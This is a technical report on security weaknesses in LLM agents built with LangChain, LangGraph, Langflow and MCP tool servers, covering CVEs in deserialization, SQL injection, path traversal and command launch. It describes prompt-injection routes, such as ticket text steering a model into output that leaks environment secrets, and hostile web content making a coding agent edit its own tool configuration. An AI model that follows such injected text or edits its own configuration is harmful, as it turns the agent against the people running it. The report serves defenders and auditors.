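# Security, Auditing and Trust Gaps in LLM Agents Built with Orchestration Frameworks and Tool Servers

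## How an LLM agent is built and where its parts trust each other

An LLM agent is a large language model (LLM) that software runs in a loop. The model outputs a request for an action, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the model uses that result to generate its next request. The actions go through tools, which are functions that query a database, read a file or send a message. Because each step can depend on earlier results, an agent can handle tasks that nobody scripted in advance. For the same reason, text from strangers can influence programs that hold passwords and can change or delete data. An agent's safety depends partly on its model, but much of it depends on the software around the model and on what each piece of that software accepts from the others without checking.

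For example, an online shop might use an LLM support agent that reads customers' tickets, looks up their orders in a database and sends email. A support worker runs the agent as a desktop application. A customer has written to ask where order 4471 is.

### The agent loop

The model only reads and produces text, so it cannot open the ticket system or the database itself. An orchestration framework handles everything else. Frameworks such as LangChain, LangGraph and Langflow are libraries or platforms that run the loop and manage prompts, memory and saved state. At the start, the framework gives the model a list of the available tools. Each entry has a name, a plain-language description and a schema that lists the tool's arguments and their types.

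The model's reply is a structured request. *ToFu* (2026), a paper on attacks at the points where model, framework and tools connect, writes it as C = ⟨T, {a₁ = v₁, …, aₙ = vₙ}⟩, where T is the tool and each argument a has a value v. For the customer's ticket, the request might be `find_order(order_id = "4471")`. The framework parses this text, finds the code for the named tool and runs it with the value the model supplied. The output, which shows that the parcel left the warehouse on Tuesday, goes back to the model as more text. The model then produces a second request, for `send_email`, with an address and a message.

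A common version of this loop is ReAct, in which the model repeatedly writes a thought, takes an action and observes the result. According to *TrustShiftProbe* (2026), the software adds every observation to a single context window, the text the model reads at each step. By the time the model writes the email, that window contains the shop's instructions, the tool descriptions, the customer's ticket and the database record, one after another.

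### The Model Context Protocol

Each framework used to define its own tool interface, so tool developers had to write a separate adapter for each one, according to *Governed MCP* (2026). In November 2024 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard to replace those adapters. A developer can now write one tool server, a program that offers functions to agents, and any application that supports MCP can use it. Frameworks keep their own internal formats and translate between those and MCP. LangChain's adapter, an example in AI Engineer's *Model Context Protocol*, loads the tools from an MCP server and passes them to an agent whose model the developer chooses separately.

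The Model Context Protocol (MCP) spread quickly. Its release post of 28 July (Model Context Protocol, 2026) reported nearly half a billion monthly downloads of the main software development kits, and Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) counted more than 950 servers in Claude's directory.

The Model Context Protocol (2026) architecture overview defines three roles in MCP: host, client and server. The host is the AI application the user runs, which here is the shop's desktop application with the framework inside it. The host creates one client for each tool server, and each client communicates only with its own server. The support agent uses three servers (tickets, orders, email), so its host has three clients.

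The ticket and email servers are remote. The companies that provide those services run them, and clients connect over HTTP. The orders server is local. The host starts it as a process on the support worker's machine and exchanges messages with it through standard input and output. The difference matters for security. Padilla (2026) notes in *Exposed by Design*, a survey of MCP servers on the public internet, that a local server runs under the user's identity and inherits the user's files and process environment. Remote servers often sit on commercial hosting platforms that give them a public address and require no login of their own. Jaiswal (2026) explains in *MCP 2026-07-28* that MCP's designers initially had the local case in mind, with a single desktop application talking to a process on the same machine.

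In MCP terms, the request about order 4471 runs as follows:

1. Each client asks its server for a list of tools. Every entry contains a name, usually a description of what the tool does and when to use it, and a schema for the inputs.
2. The host merges the three lists into one registry and shows it to the model.
3. The model produces its request for `find_order`. The host intercepts it and passes it to the client connected to the orders server.
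4. The client sends the server a message with the tool's name and arguments.
5. The server hands the arguments to the tool's handler, the piece of code that queries the database, and returns the result as text or other content.
6. The host adds that result to the conversation, and the model continues.

The protocol's 28 July 2026 revision removed the opening handshake between client and server and the protocol-level sessions that followed it, so every request now carries its own protocol version and client details. Older descriptions and some recent ones, including Padilla's, are out of date on this point.

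### Trust boundaries in the support agent

A trust boundary is a point where data or authority passes between parts that should not rely on each other without a check. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) ranks the parts of an MCP system by how much trust they deserve, from most to least: the host, the client, the server, and the outside services and databases that the server uses. The host should not accept the server's data without checking it. The support agent has seven trust boundaries where a builder can fail to follow this advice.

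**Saved data to framework.** An agent may ask a customer a question and wait two days for the answer. The framework saves the state of the conversation to a store and loads it when the answer arrives. Some formats for saved program objects can carry instructions for rebuilding those objects, and a framework that follows the instructions will run code supplied by whoever last wrote to the store. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance from the US National Security Agency, describes a similar danger in MCP, whose implementations often load incoming structured objects without strict validation.

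**Configuration to process launch.** The host starts the orders server by running a command stored in a configuration entry. Anyone who can change that entry, or persuade the support worker to add a new one, can choose a program that will run with the host's privileges. If that person is an outsider, this is remote code execution, the ability to run programs of one's choice on someone else's machine.

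The NSA's example of remote code execution is a flaw in MCP Inspector, a related program that developers use to test tool servers. MCP Inspector accepted unverified input, and crafted messages could make it run an attacker's code until version 0.14.1 fixed the flaw. The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-49596. A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier is a public label that lets software makers, researchers and users refer to the same flaw. Many CVEs also have a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). A high score does not mean that many machines have the flaw or that anyone has exploited it.

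**Model output to tool code.** The model wrote the order number in the request after reading a stranger's ticket. A schema that requires only a string accepts almost any string. If the handler inserts the value directly into a database query or system command, a customer who can influence the model may also be able to influence the query or command.

*Agent Smith in Action* (2026), an automated analysis of MCP tools, points out that a server can check every tool locally and still permit unsafe behaviour when tools exchange data. For example, an agent could leak data by looking up one customer's order and emailing it to another customer, even though each call is valid and harmless on its own.

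**Credential to service.** The orders server logs in to the database with its own credential, such as a token (here, a digital credential that lets its holder use a service, not the unit of text that models process). *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) examines an arrangement in which the database receives only the tool server's identity, with no information about which agent is behind the call or why. The tool server may not have any more information than that. Schneider, in *Why MCP security is different*, observes that an MCP request does not inherently identify the user who started it, and the client details that requests have carried since July identify an application and its version, not a person.

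This setup can create a confused deputy, a program induced to use its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. The customer has no right to see other people's orders, but the orders server is authorized to access them and will fetch any order whose number arrives in a well-formed request, unless its developer has added a check on who is asking. The July revision tightened MCP's authorization rules, but authorization remains optional.

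**Tool text to model.** Tool descriptions and results reach the model as text, in the same context window as the shop's instructions. Prompt injection exploits this by placing text in the material a model reads that the model follows as if it were an instruction from its user. That text could be in the customer's ticket or in a tool description, whose author may be a company the shop has never dealt with. *MCPShield* (2026) observes that, with MCP, the agent's developer no longer controls the descriptions or the results once third parties supply the servers. Format checks offer little help because, as *TrustShiftProbe* notes, a malicious server can steer an agent while every message it sends conforms to the schema.

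The design principles in the Model Context Protocol architecture specification state that a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers, and that the host enforces this separation. This limits the information a server can access, but it does much less to limit the effects of a server's text, because the model reads the output of all three servers together and can call any of them.

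**Approved version to current version.** The support worker approved the email server at installation, but the server's operator can change its code or descriptions afterwards. MCP lets a server notify clients that its tool list has changed. The host then refreshes the registry so that the model can use the new tools in the same conversation. According to the NSA, a server the user already trusts can often gain new capabilities or access to new data without fresh approval.

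**Action to log.** If a customer's address ends up in the wrong inbox, the shop will want an audit log, a record complete and reliable enough to establish who did what, when and with whose authority. The database's log may show only a query from the orders server's account. The NSA found that many MCP implementations keep no log or record only minimal operational details. The July revision deprecated the protocol's own logging feature in favour of general-purpose tools.

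### Duties the specification leaves to implementers

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification for tools and MCP's *Security Best Practices* address most of these boundaries by assigning duties to the developers of clients and servers. In both documents, MUST marks a requirement and SHOULD marks a recommendation that a developer may set aside for good reason.

| Boundary | Duty | Who bears it |
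|---|---|---|
| Saved data to framework | None: MCP does not govern how an application manages its own context | Framework developer, outside MCP |
| Configuration to process launch | MUST show the full command and obtain approval before a one-click setup runs it; SHOULD run the server in a sandbox | Client |
| Model output to tool code | MUST validate all tool inputs | Server |
| Credential to service | MUST implement access controls; MUST NOT accept tokens meant for another service | Server |
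| Tool text to model | MUST treat a tool's annotations (hints about its behaviour) as untrusted unless the server is trusted; SHOULD validate results before the model reads them | Client |
| Approved version to current version | SHOULD notify subscribed clients when the tool list changes | Server |
| Action to log | SHOULD log tool use for audit | Client |

Even a requirement marked MUST has an effect only if developers follow it. A client cannot tell from the messages whether a server validates its inputs, because servers that do and servers that don't can return identical replies to an ordinary request. After setting out principles on user consent, data privacy and tool safety, the Model Context Protocol specification states that "MCP itself cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level" and recommends that implementers build consent flows and access controls.

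The specification does not strictly require user consent for tool calls. One of its principles is that hosts "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool", but this "must" is in lower case, and under the specification's conventions only capitalised key words are binding. The tools specification recommends, with a capitalised SHOULD, that a person always be able to refuse a call, and it leaves the form of the interaction open. A developer could therefore let the support agent send every email without anyone reviewing it and still conform.

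This division of work is defensible, because a message standard cannot check whether a support worker read a pop-up before clicking "allow", or what a handler does with an order number. MCP's designers also wanted servers to be very easy to build, which helps explain why the protocol was adopted so quickly. But the division also means that protection varies from one server to the next, and the July revision added to what developers have to get right. SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* describes the revision as shifting critical security responsibilities from the protocol to developers and platform operators. For example, now that sessions are gone, a server that needs to connect two calls issues an identifier, such as a shopping-basket number, which the model passes back as an ordinary argument. The server's developer then has to make sure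 that the caller is entitled to that basket.

*Governed MCP* draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same architecture. Every tool call passes through one standard method, whichever framework made it, so an organisation can check all calls at one gateway. The July revision makes this easier for remote servers by putting the tool's name in an HTTP header, where the gateway can read it without parsing the message body. For the support agent, the gateway could block `send_email` or restrict it to certain staff. But the tool's name alone would not show whether the model was answering the customer's question or following an instruction hidden in the ticket.

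## Saved state, templates and model output that orchestration frameworks trust

When the support agent has to wait for a customer's reply, the framework saves the agent's state (serialization) and loads it again later (deserialization). Text and numbers are easy to store. But a running program also holds objects, such as a chat message with its sender and time or a prompt template with slots to fill. A file can hold only a description of these objects.

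### How stored data can choose which code runs

A common solution is to store a recipe containing the name of the object's class (the code that defines that kind of object) and the values needed to build a new one. When the framework loads the recipe, it finds the class by name and calls its constructor, the function that sets up a new object, with those values. Many constructors only copy a few values, but some open files or contact other servers. Anyone who can write a recipe can therefore choose which constructor the server runs and what inputs it gets.

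This is safe as long as the framework writes every recipe itself, but not if an outsider can write to the store or get the framework to save outside data that looks like a recipe. Escaping keeps such data from being mistaken for a recipe. The framework alters the data as it saves it, much as a spreadsheet program puts quotation marks around a value that contains a comma. An allowlist, a fixed list of the classes that the loader may build, limits the damage if a hostile recipe gets in anyway.

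### CVE-2025-68664: a reserved key in langchain-core

The langchain-core library, on which the rest of LangChain depends, marks saved objects with a reserved key, `lc`. A dictionary (Python's term for a set of named values) that contains this key represents a LangChain object, and any other dictionary is ordinary data. According to NVD, the US government's National Vulnerability Database, CVE-2025-68664 arose because the saving functions `dumps()` and `dumpd()` did not escape ordinary dictionaries containing `lc`, meaning they did not mark them as ordinary data. The loading functions then treated those dictionaries as genuine LangChain objects.

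An outsider can supply the data through the model, without access to the saved file. Cyata (2025), the agent-security company whose researcher reported the flaw, says prompt injection can influence the metadata fields that accompany a model's reply. In the shop's case, a customer would write a ticket that leads the model to include a marked dictionary in its reply. The framework would then save and reload that reply in normal operation, for example while streaming the agent's progress to the support worker's screen. The advisory lists 12 flows with this weakness, including event streaming, logging, message history and caches.

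The most serious confirmed result was the theft of secrets. One kind of LangChain object stands in for a password or key so that developers don't have to save the real value. When loading the object, LangChain by default replaced it with the value of an environment variable. Environment variables are settings that a process receives from its operating system, and they often include passwords and keys. A hostile dictionary could name a variable and have LangChain insert its value into the rebuilt data, which might then appear in the conversation. Cyata also found a way for attackers to steal secrets without seeing the model's replies. One class on the default allowlist contacted a server as soon as LangChain created an instance of it, and the dictionary could set both the server's address and a secret to send there.

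The evidence for code execution is weaker. The allowlist included a template class that supports Jinja2, a templating language that can run Python code. Creating the template did not run any code, so code could run only if the application later filled the template in. Cyata suspected a more direct path existed but had not confirmed one.

LangChain versions 0.3.81 and 1.2.5 fix the flaw by wrapping any ordinary dictionary containing `lc` so that the loader reads it as data. LangChain's developers also changed the loader, according to *LangDrained* (Tokarev, 2026), a study by the data-security company Cyera. Application developers can now restrict which classes it builds, and by default it blocks Jinja2 templates and no longer reads secrets from the environment. These changes would limit the harm if someone found another place where the escape was missing. The JavaScript version of LangChain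 had a closely related flaw, CVE-2025-68665.

The organisation that issued CVE-2025-68664 scored its severity at 9.3, while NVD scored it at 8.2. Cyata cites about 98 million downloads of LangChain in the month before disclosure, but that figure is a poor measure of exposure. Automated builds download the same package repeatedly, and an application is at risk only if it uses an affected flow and lets outsiders influence the data in it.

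### LangGraph's saved checkpoints

LangGraph extends LangChain for agents that keep state. At each step of an agent's work, a component called a checkpointer saves a checkpoint to a database such as SQLite, PostgreSQL or Redis. *From SQLi to RCE* (Porat, 2026), a report from the security company Check Point, shows how combining two flaws in this system allows remote code execution.

The first step in the chain was CVE-2025-67644, a flaw in how the SQLite checkpointer searched old checkpoints. An application can filter a search by field, for example to find checkpoints with a certain customer's `user_id`. The checkpointer passed the value to the database separately from the query, so the database could treat it only as data. But the checkpointer pasted the field's name directly into the query. Anyone who could choose that name could rewrite the query, an attack known as SQL injection. *GHSA-9rwj-6rc7-p77c*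 (2025), the advisory in OSV's database of open-source flaws, gives the example of a search that ignores its filter and returns every checkpoint. In the shop, one customer could read every other customer's conversation with the agent.

Porat saw that a rewritten query could also return a row that had never been in the database, and LangGraph would deserialize the checkpoint in that row like any other. LangGraph usually stored checkpoints in MessagePack (msgpack), a compact binary format that it had extended with instructions for rebuilding Python objects. These instructions could name almost any function available to Python because the loader had no allowlist, a flaw tracked as CVE-2026-28277. With both flaws present, an outsider who controlled the field names in a search could run code on the server.

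This was possible only if a team hosted LangGraph itself with the SQLite checkpointer and let users search past checkpoints and supply the names of the fields to filter by. LangChain's managed service runs PostgreSQL and does not let customers install their own checkpointer, so it was not vulnerable.

Published accounts of these flaws disagree about their CVE numbers and the conditions under which they apply. Porat's timeline misprints CVE-2026-28277 as CVE-2026-28227. OSV's *CVE-2026-28277* (2026), a copy of the CVE record, names the SQLite package and still reports no public patch, whereas the advisory lists the main `langgraph` package and a fixed version. Some secondary accounts also confuse this flaw with CVE-2025-64439, an earlier one in a different storage format. The following list is based on the advisories and Porat's report.

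| CVE | Affected part | What an attacker needs | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-64439 | Checkpoints in JSON, a text format | A way to get a crafted value saved in a checkpoint | langgraph-checkpoint 3.0 |
| CVE-2025-67644 | Search in the SQLite checkpointer | Control of the filter's field names | langgraph-checkpoint-sqlite 3.0.1 |
| CVE-2026-27022 | Search in the Redis checkpointer | Control of the filter's field names | langgraph-checkpoint-redis 1.0.2 |
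| CVE-2026-28277 | Checkpoints in msgpack | Write access to stored checkpoints, or the SQLite flaw | langgraph 1.0.10, with strict mode optional |
| CVE-2026-48775 | Checkpoints in JSON | Write access to stored checkpoints | langgraph-checkpoint 4.1.1 |

In the advisory for CVE-2026-28277, reproduced in GCVE's *GHSA-G48C-2WQR-H844* (2026), LangGraph's maintainers describe the flaw as useful only to someone who already has privileged write access to the checkpoints, and they know of no practical way to exploit it in existing deployments. This seems to contradict Porat, whose attack needed no write access, but the dates explain most of the difference. Porat reported the flaws in November 2025, LangChain fixed the SQLite search on 10 December, and the msgpack advisory followed on 5 March 2026. By then, Porat's attack no longer worked on an up-to-date installation, but it still worked on a server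 with the old SQLite package.

The maintainers also say in the SQLite advisory that users who can choose field names probably already have permission to query the checkpoint database, so the injection may give them nothing new. That could be true of an administrator's console, but not of the case Tokarev describes, in which a company lets employees look up their own conversations with an agent and one of them retrieves everyone's. The combined attack also allowed an attacker to run programs on the server, which permission to read checkpoints does not.

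CVE-2025-64439 had a looser condition than the msgpack flaw. According to OSV's *GHSA-wwqv-p2pp-99h5* (2025), the application only had to save untrusted data in its checkpoints and use the default serializer, which sometimes fell back from msgpack to JSON. Many agents routinely save untrusted data because their state includes conversations with customers. The attacker still had to get a structured value of the right kind into that state and trigger the fallback.

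The fix for CVE-2026-28277 is only partial unless the operator turns on LangGraph's new strict mode, in which the loader builds only a small set of safe types and any others the developer has listed. Strict mode is off by default, and without it the loader still builds unlisted objects and logs a warning. Even with strict mode on, some checkpointers don't support the allowlist, and a developer's own loading code can bypass it. The default keeps existing applications from breaking when old checkpoints contain unusual objects, but it also means a team can install the patched version and keep most of the old behaviour.

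Other parts of LangGraph needed similar repairs. OSV's *GHSA-mhr3-j7m5-c7c9* (2026) describes unsafe deserialization in LangGraph's cache, which affected only applications that had turned caching on. In July 2026, eight months after the first repair, the maintainers restricted the JSON loader again because it could still build unexpected objects. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2573* (2026), the advisory for that change, recommends restricting who can write to the checkpoint store. For the shop, this means protecting the checkpoint store as carefully as the agent's program files.

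### CVE-2026-34070: files named in a prompt configuration

LangChain can also load prompt templates from configuration files. A configuration may include sample questions and answers for the model to imitate, or it may give the path of another file that contains them. Tokarev found that the loading functions opened any path listed in the configuration without checking whether it led outside the intended folder, a flaw known as path traversal.

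An attacker could therefore supply a configuration that pointed to a file of passwords or keys elsewhere on the server. LangChain would read the file and insert its contents into the prompt as if they were samples. The loader accepted only JSON, YAML and plain-text files, but Tokarev points out that many programs keep their credentials in those formats. The flaw has a CVSS score of 7.5.

In Tokarev's example, a company lets users share prompt templates, and an attacker shares a useful-looking one that reads the server's credentials whenever someone loads it. The credentials end up inside a prompt, so the attacker still needs a way to see that prompt or make the model repeat it, a step the example omits. An application whose developers write all the configurations themselves is not exposed. LangChain has released a patch. The standard defence is to work out the full file path before reading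 and refuse any file outside an approved folder.

### Langflow and fixes that left a way in

Langflow is a web application for building agents from ready-made components or ones that users write in Python. It is designed to run users' code, just as an MCP configuration entry is designed to launch a program. Its security therefore depends heavily on checking who sends the code.

Langflow failed to make that check in CVE-2025-3248. It has an endpoint, a web address that accepts requests from programs, for testing whether a custom component's code is valid. The test could run parts of the code, and the endpoint did not require a login. Langflow's developers then added a login requirement. CVE-2026-33017 involved another endpoint, which builds flows that their owners have made public. It accepted code from visitors who had not logged in, and attackers reportedly began exploiting it within 20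 hours of disclosure.

Both endpoints were involved in another flaw, CVE-2026-9198, which was rated 9.8 and published on 2 July by IBM (2026), which handles Langflow's vulnerability reports. The flaw involved the code-testing endpoint and auto-login, a feature that signs users in as superusers, with full administrative rights, without asking for a password. Langflow's developers intended auto-login for development machines, but it was on by default. When it was on, any caller could get past the login requirement by first obtaining a superuser session. IBM's *Unauthenticated Superuser Token Issuance via Auto-Login Endpoint* adds that the resulting tokens were valid for 365 days. Loose cross-site settings could also have let a malicious website steal one.

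A denylist was meant to keep components that run code out of public flows. According to IBM, CVE-2026-13448 arose because the list omitted several of them. Developers have to update a denylist whenever they add such a component, whereas an allowlist blocks new components until someone approves them. Allowlists can fail too, as IBM's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Langflow OSS PythonREPLComponent via Builtins Injection* shows. Langflow's Python interpreter component allowed only a mathematics module by default, but it left Python's built-in functions available, including some that can load any other module. With auto-login on, a stranger could reach the component without an account.

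IBM's bulletin of 28 October 2026 covered four more flaws in Langflow. The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026) lists two with scores of 9.8 that attackers could exploit without an account. CVE-2026-93680 let them bypass authentication, and CVE-2026-110186 let them run code. Langflow can act as a tool server and offer its flows to other agents, and IBM linked one of the four flaws to the listing of tools over MCP. IBM described another as an incomplete fix to an auto-login control.

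Trent (2026), in *MCP as the New Attack Surface*, connects that incomplete repair to CVE-2026-93680. Earlier fixes had shortened the life of the tokens, but an anonymous caller could still obtain a superuser session, so expiry did little to stop an attacker who could request a new token at any time. IBM's *Langflow is affected by multiple authentication bypass, path traversal, authorization* describes another incomplete fix elsewhere in the product, in which an MCP login check overlooked the default setting and so treated callers without credentials as the superuser.

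Version 1.13.0, released on 22 October, fixed the four flaws and turned auto-login off by default. It is unclear from the bulletin whether servers with auto-login already off were vulnerable, so their operators had reason to upgrade too. IBM offered no workaround for operators who could not upgrade.

Judging by these bulletins, Langflow's fixes often closed one route to a privileged function and left others open. The number of flaws is weaker evidence, because a large batch, such as the 29 further CVE records IBM published on 29 October, may mean that people are looking harder. Intruder's *CVE-2026-127067* (2026) lists another flaw, published on 3 December, which also affects version 1.13.0. This flaw involves a mix-up between user storage and flow storage, and an attacker needs an account to exploit it, so it does not show that the auto-login repair has failed.

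### Which flaws attackers have used

The strongest evidence of real attacks concerns Langflow. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. According to The Hacker News, the catalogue contained six Langflow flaws as of 30 October 2026, the latest being CVE-2026-9198, added in August. Neither of the critical flaws from IBM's October bulletin was among them. Metasploit, a public toolkit for security testing, already had a module for CVE-2026-93680, but the module only lists a server's tools and does not run code there. In September, *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* (Arghire, 2026) reported attacks on another flaw, CVE-2026-0768, which lets outsiders run Python code without logging in.

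CrowdSec's *CVE-2026-33497* (2026) reports that 275 IP addresses sent requests matching a Langflow file-reading flaw between 19 and 31 August. This count of attempted attacks needs caution, because some requests may have been scans and others may have reached servers that already had the fix. A successful request could expose the key that Langflow uses to sign its login tokens. An attacker with that key could forge a token even after an upgrade, so CrowdSec advises operators to replace the key as well as upgrade.

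Published evidence shows that attacks on LangChain and LangGraph are possible. Cyata, Porat and Tokarev demonstrated or described such attacks but reported no victims. LangGraph's maintainers wrote in their advisories for CVE-2026-28277 and CVE-2026-48775 that they had no evidence of exploitation. One likely reason for the contrast with Langflow is that Langflow is a complete server with known addresses, so one attack works against many installations. LangChain is a library inside other people's applications, and an attacker has to find a suitable path through each one. The lack of reported attacks on CVE-2025-68664 is only mildly reassuring, because a victim might notice nothing unusual if a secret leaked through ordinary event streaming.

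### Old flaws and a new route for hostile data

Tokarev calls the three LangChain and LangGraph flaws in the Cyera study "Classic AppSec [application security] bugs, now living in AI infrastructure." The description is mostly right. Web developers have dealt with SQL injection and path traversal for decades. An attacker can exploit the SQLite and Langflow flaws without a language model, by sending a hostile request straight to the server. In the prompt-loading flaw, the damage begins when LangChain opens the file, before any model has read the prompt.

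CVE-2025-68664 fits the description less well. A missing escape is an old mistake, and Tokarev compares the flaw to Log4Shell, the 2021 vulnerability in which the Log4j logging library treated a marker in ordinary text as an instruction. But here the hostile data takes a different route. A sentence in a customer's support ticket can lead the model to produce structured data that the framework then handles as part of its own records. A developer who checks every web form and uploaded file could easily miss this, because the hostile data arrives in a reply from the company's own model provider.

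Second-order injection in web security is a partial precedent. In that attack, an application stores hostile input safely but mishandles it when reading it back. A model makes such paths harder to trace because it can turn a plain-English request into a data structure that appeared nowhere in the original text, so searching tickets for the reserved key would not reliably catch the attack. However, the attack is less dependable with a model, which has to produce the right structure in the right field.

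Cyata therefore advises developers to treat model metadata, tool output, retrieved documents and message history as untrusted, even when the application loads them from its own store. Older defences still work on such data. For example, LangChain's developers fixed CVE-2025-68664 by escaping one key and tightening the loader's defaults, which does not depend on the model detecting a hostile ticket.

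## Tool servers that start as commands on the user's machine

The configuration entry for a local tool server names a program that the host is supposed to run. The shop's orders server starts this way whenever the support worker opens the desktop application. A saved checkpoint, by contrast, runs code only if a framework mishandles it.

### What the host does with a configuration entry

An entry contains a command, its arguments and any environment variables to set. The client runs the command and communicates with the new process over standard input and output, which MCP calls the stdio transport. The process can access the support worker's files and environment variables, and it can reach the same networks as the worker's machine.

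This access is usually intentional. Obsidian Security's *1-Click RCE in Flowise (CVE-2026-40933)* points out that many tools need local files, code repositories or a browser to be useful. The stdio transport needs no open network port or login, so a local server is easy to set up.

The official MCP software development kits (SDKs) don't check that the command starts a tool server. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* reports that if the command does something else, the SDK returns an error only after the command has run. Previewing a server carries the same risk, because the host has to start the server to find out which tools it offers. A "test connection" button can therefore run a program the user has not yet decided to install.

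None of this is a problem if the support worker wrote the entry for a program they trust. They could have run the same program by hand, so the entry gives nobody any new power. The program could still be malicious, as could any package a developer downloads.

This is dangerous when someone with less authority can write the entry. Suppose the shop moves its agent to a shared web server and gives every employee a form for adding tool servers. A temporary worker could then use the form to run programs on a machine they cannot log in to, which also holds the database password and everyone's conversations. With a project file or a marketplace listing, a stranger writes the entry and the user's own machine runs it.

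### OX Security's disclosure

In April 2026 the security company OX Security reported this pattern across the MCP ecosystem, after more than 30 private disclosures to software makers. Its *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* groups the flaws by how a hostile entry reaches the host.

| Route | How the entry arrives | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Open configuration | A web form or programming interface accepts a complete server entry | Langflow, LiteLLM, GPT Researcher |
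| Weak filter | The product limits which programs an entry can name, but a permitted program can run other code | Flowise, Upsonic |
| Prompt injection | Hostile text leads a coding agent to edit its own MCP configuration | Windsurf |
| Hidden option | The web page offers only remote servers, but the software behind it still accepts an entry for a local one | Letta, DocsGPT |

OX Security's research summary, *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers*, also lists four routes, but its fourth is malicious marketplace listings, which nine of eleven registries accepted in a trial. The disclosure therefore covers five routes in all.

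The strongest evidence is that OX Security's researchers ran commands on six live platforms. They told ITPro that these were "official services of real companies with real paying customers" (*AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*). One was Letta, a platform for agents with long-term memory, where the researchers needed only an ordinary account. The advisory also lists DocsGPT's production servers as affected. Letta and DocsGPT have since fixed their hosted services.

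Langflow was easier to attack because auto-login let any visitor add a tool server. OX Security reported this on 11 January 2026, and Langflow's maintainers first acknowledged it directly on 18 March.

Obsidian found that a shared file could deliver the entry in Flowise, a visual editor for building agents. Flowise users often exchange agent designs as files. When a user imported one, Flowise started the command of any server in the design to try to list its tools. It did this without asking for approval, before the user had saved or run anything. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-54149 Detail*, MaxKB, an open-source assistant for companies, had a related flaw in its tool imports, but the command ran only once a chat used the imported tool.

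### How many systems are exposed

OX Security counts more than 7,000 publicly accessible servers and estimates that there are up to 200,000 vulnerable instances. The summary gives no derivation for the estimate. The 150 million downloads in the title, like LangChain's download figures, are a poor guide to exposure.

Even the 7,000 servers counted may not all be vulnerable, because the flaw requires software that launches tool servers and lets an outsider influence the entry. Abderrahmane Smimite audited the tool server of the compliance product CISO Assistant after the disclosure and found that the flaw could not occur there, because that server never starts another one. OX Security also made a narrower count, finding 915 public Langflow installations through Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines. The researchers had a working attack on Langflow, though some of the 915 installations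 may have had auto-login switched off.

### Checking the CVE table

OX Security's summary table lists CVE-2026-33224 for both Bisheng and Jaaz, so its ten rows contain only nine CVE numbers. The correct number for Jaaz is CVE-2026-30616, according to OX Security's longer advisory and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-30616* (2026), a record kept by Spain's national cybersecurity institute. That leaves CVE-2026-33224 for Bisheng, but the evidence is weak because Vulners' *CVE-2026-33224* (2026) is only a candidate entry that relies on press coverage.

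Some severity ratings differ as well. OX Security rates the Windsurf flaw critical, but INCIBE's *CVE-2026-30615* (2026) scores it 8.0 out of 10, which counts as high. OX Security's advisory rates the Flowise flaw high, but OSV's *CVE-2026-40933* (2026) scores it 9.9.

| Product | CVE | OX Security's rating | Score in the public record | Who could supply the command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaaz | CVE-2026-30616 | Critical | 7.3 (high) | Anyone who could reach the application over a network |
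| Windsurf | CVE-2026-30615 | Critical | 8.0 (high) | The author of web content that the agent reads |
| LiteLLM | CVE-2026-30623 | Critical | 9.8 (critical) | A user with a valid key |
| Flowise | CVE-2026-40933 | High | 9.9 (critical) | A logged-in user, or the author of a file that one imports |
| Bisheng | CVE-2026-33224 | Critical | None | Anyone who registers, since registration is open |

The LiteLLM flaw's severity score of 9.8 is doubtful. LiteLLM is a gateway that companies use to send requests to many models and manage their keys in one place. The score comes from INCIBE's *CVE-2026-30623* (2026), published in July, three months after the disclosure. A score that high normally assumes an attacker with no account, but Dholakia and Jaffer (2026) write in *Security Update*, LiteLLM's own report on the flaw, that an attacker needed a valid LiteLLM key.

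Attackers have since exploited a flaw of this kind in LiteLLM, CVE-2026-42271, which CISA added to its catalogue of exploited flaws in June 2026 (The Hacker News, 2026). Two functions for previewing a tool server before saving it accepted a complete entry from any logged-in user. A stolen low-level key was therefore enough to take over a gateway that often holds a company's keys to several model providers. Version 1.83.7 fixed the flaw and was also the first stable release to fix the one OX Security had reported.

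### Whose job it is to check the command

OX Security asked Anthropic to change MCP so that every product built on it would be safer. Anthropic declined, saying the behaviour was expected. By OX Security's account, Anthropic considers the stdio design a secure default and expects developers to check whatever they pass to it. Anthropic did not object to the researchers publishing their findings.

Several other software makers gave similar answers. The advisory's list of rejected reports includes LangChain's MCP adapters, NVIDIA's agent toolkit, Cursor and Gemini CLI. Some replied that their product is meant to run code, and others said that their library only carries messages, so the developers who use it are responsible for the result.

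OX Security's best argument is that so many teams made the same mistake. The SDK function that starts a server takes the command as ordinary text, and many developers connected a web form to it without seeing any warning. Other researchers had already independently found the same problem in products such as LibreChat and WeKnora.

Two outside assessments disagree with OX Security about where the flaw lies. In *The 'mother of all AI supply chains' advisory*, Smimite places it in the hosts that let untrusted people write entries, and considers "the core of MCP" an overstatement. Obsidian also doesn't consider the stdio launch a vulnerability in itself. Its rule of thumb is that the launch becomes one when a less trusted person or file can influence what a more trusted system runs, and no permission check, isolation or explicit approval is in place.

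Under that rule, a shared platform such as Langflow is clearly a problem, while a developer's own laptop is not. Obsidian finds applications such as GPT Researcher and Agent Zero harder to judge because their developers built them for one person on one machine, often with no login, but some users put them on the public internet. The maintainers treated the behaviour as normal for a local tool.

Neither Smimite nor Obsidian is fully disinterested. Smimite was reassuring a product's users, and Obsidian sells security services and had itself reported the Flowise flaw. But Obsidian's rule fits the cases well. If launching a program from a configuration file were a flaw in itself, much ordinary software would be flawed.

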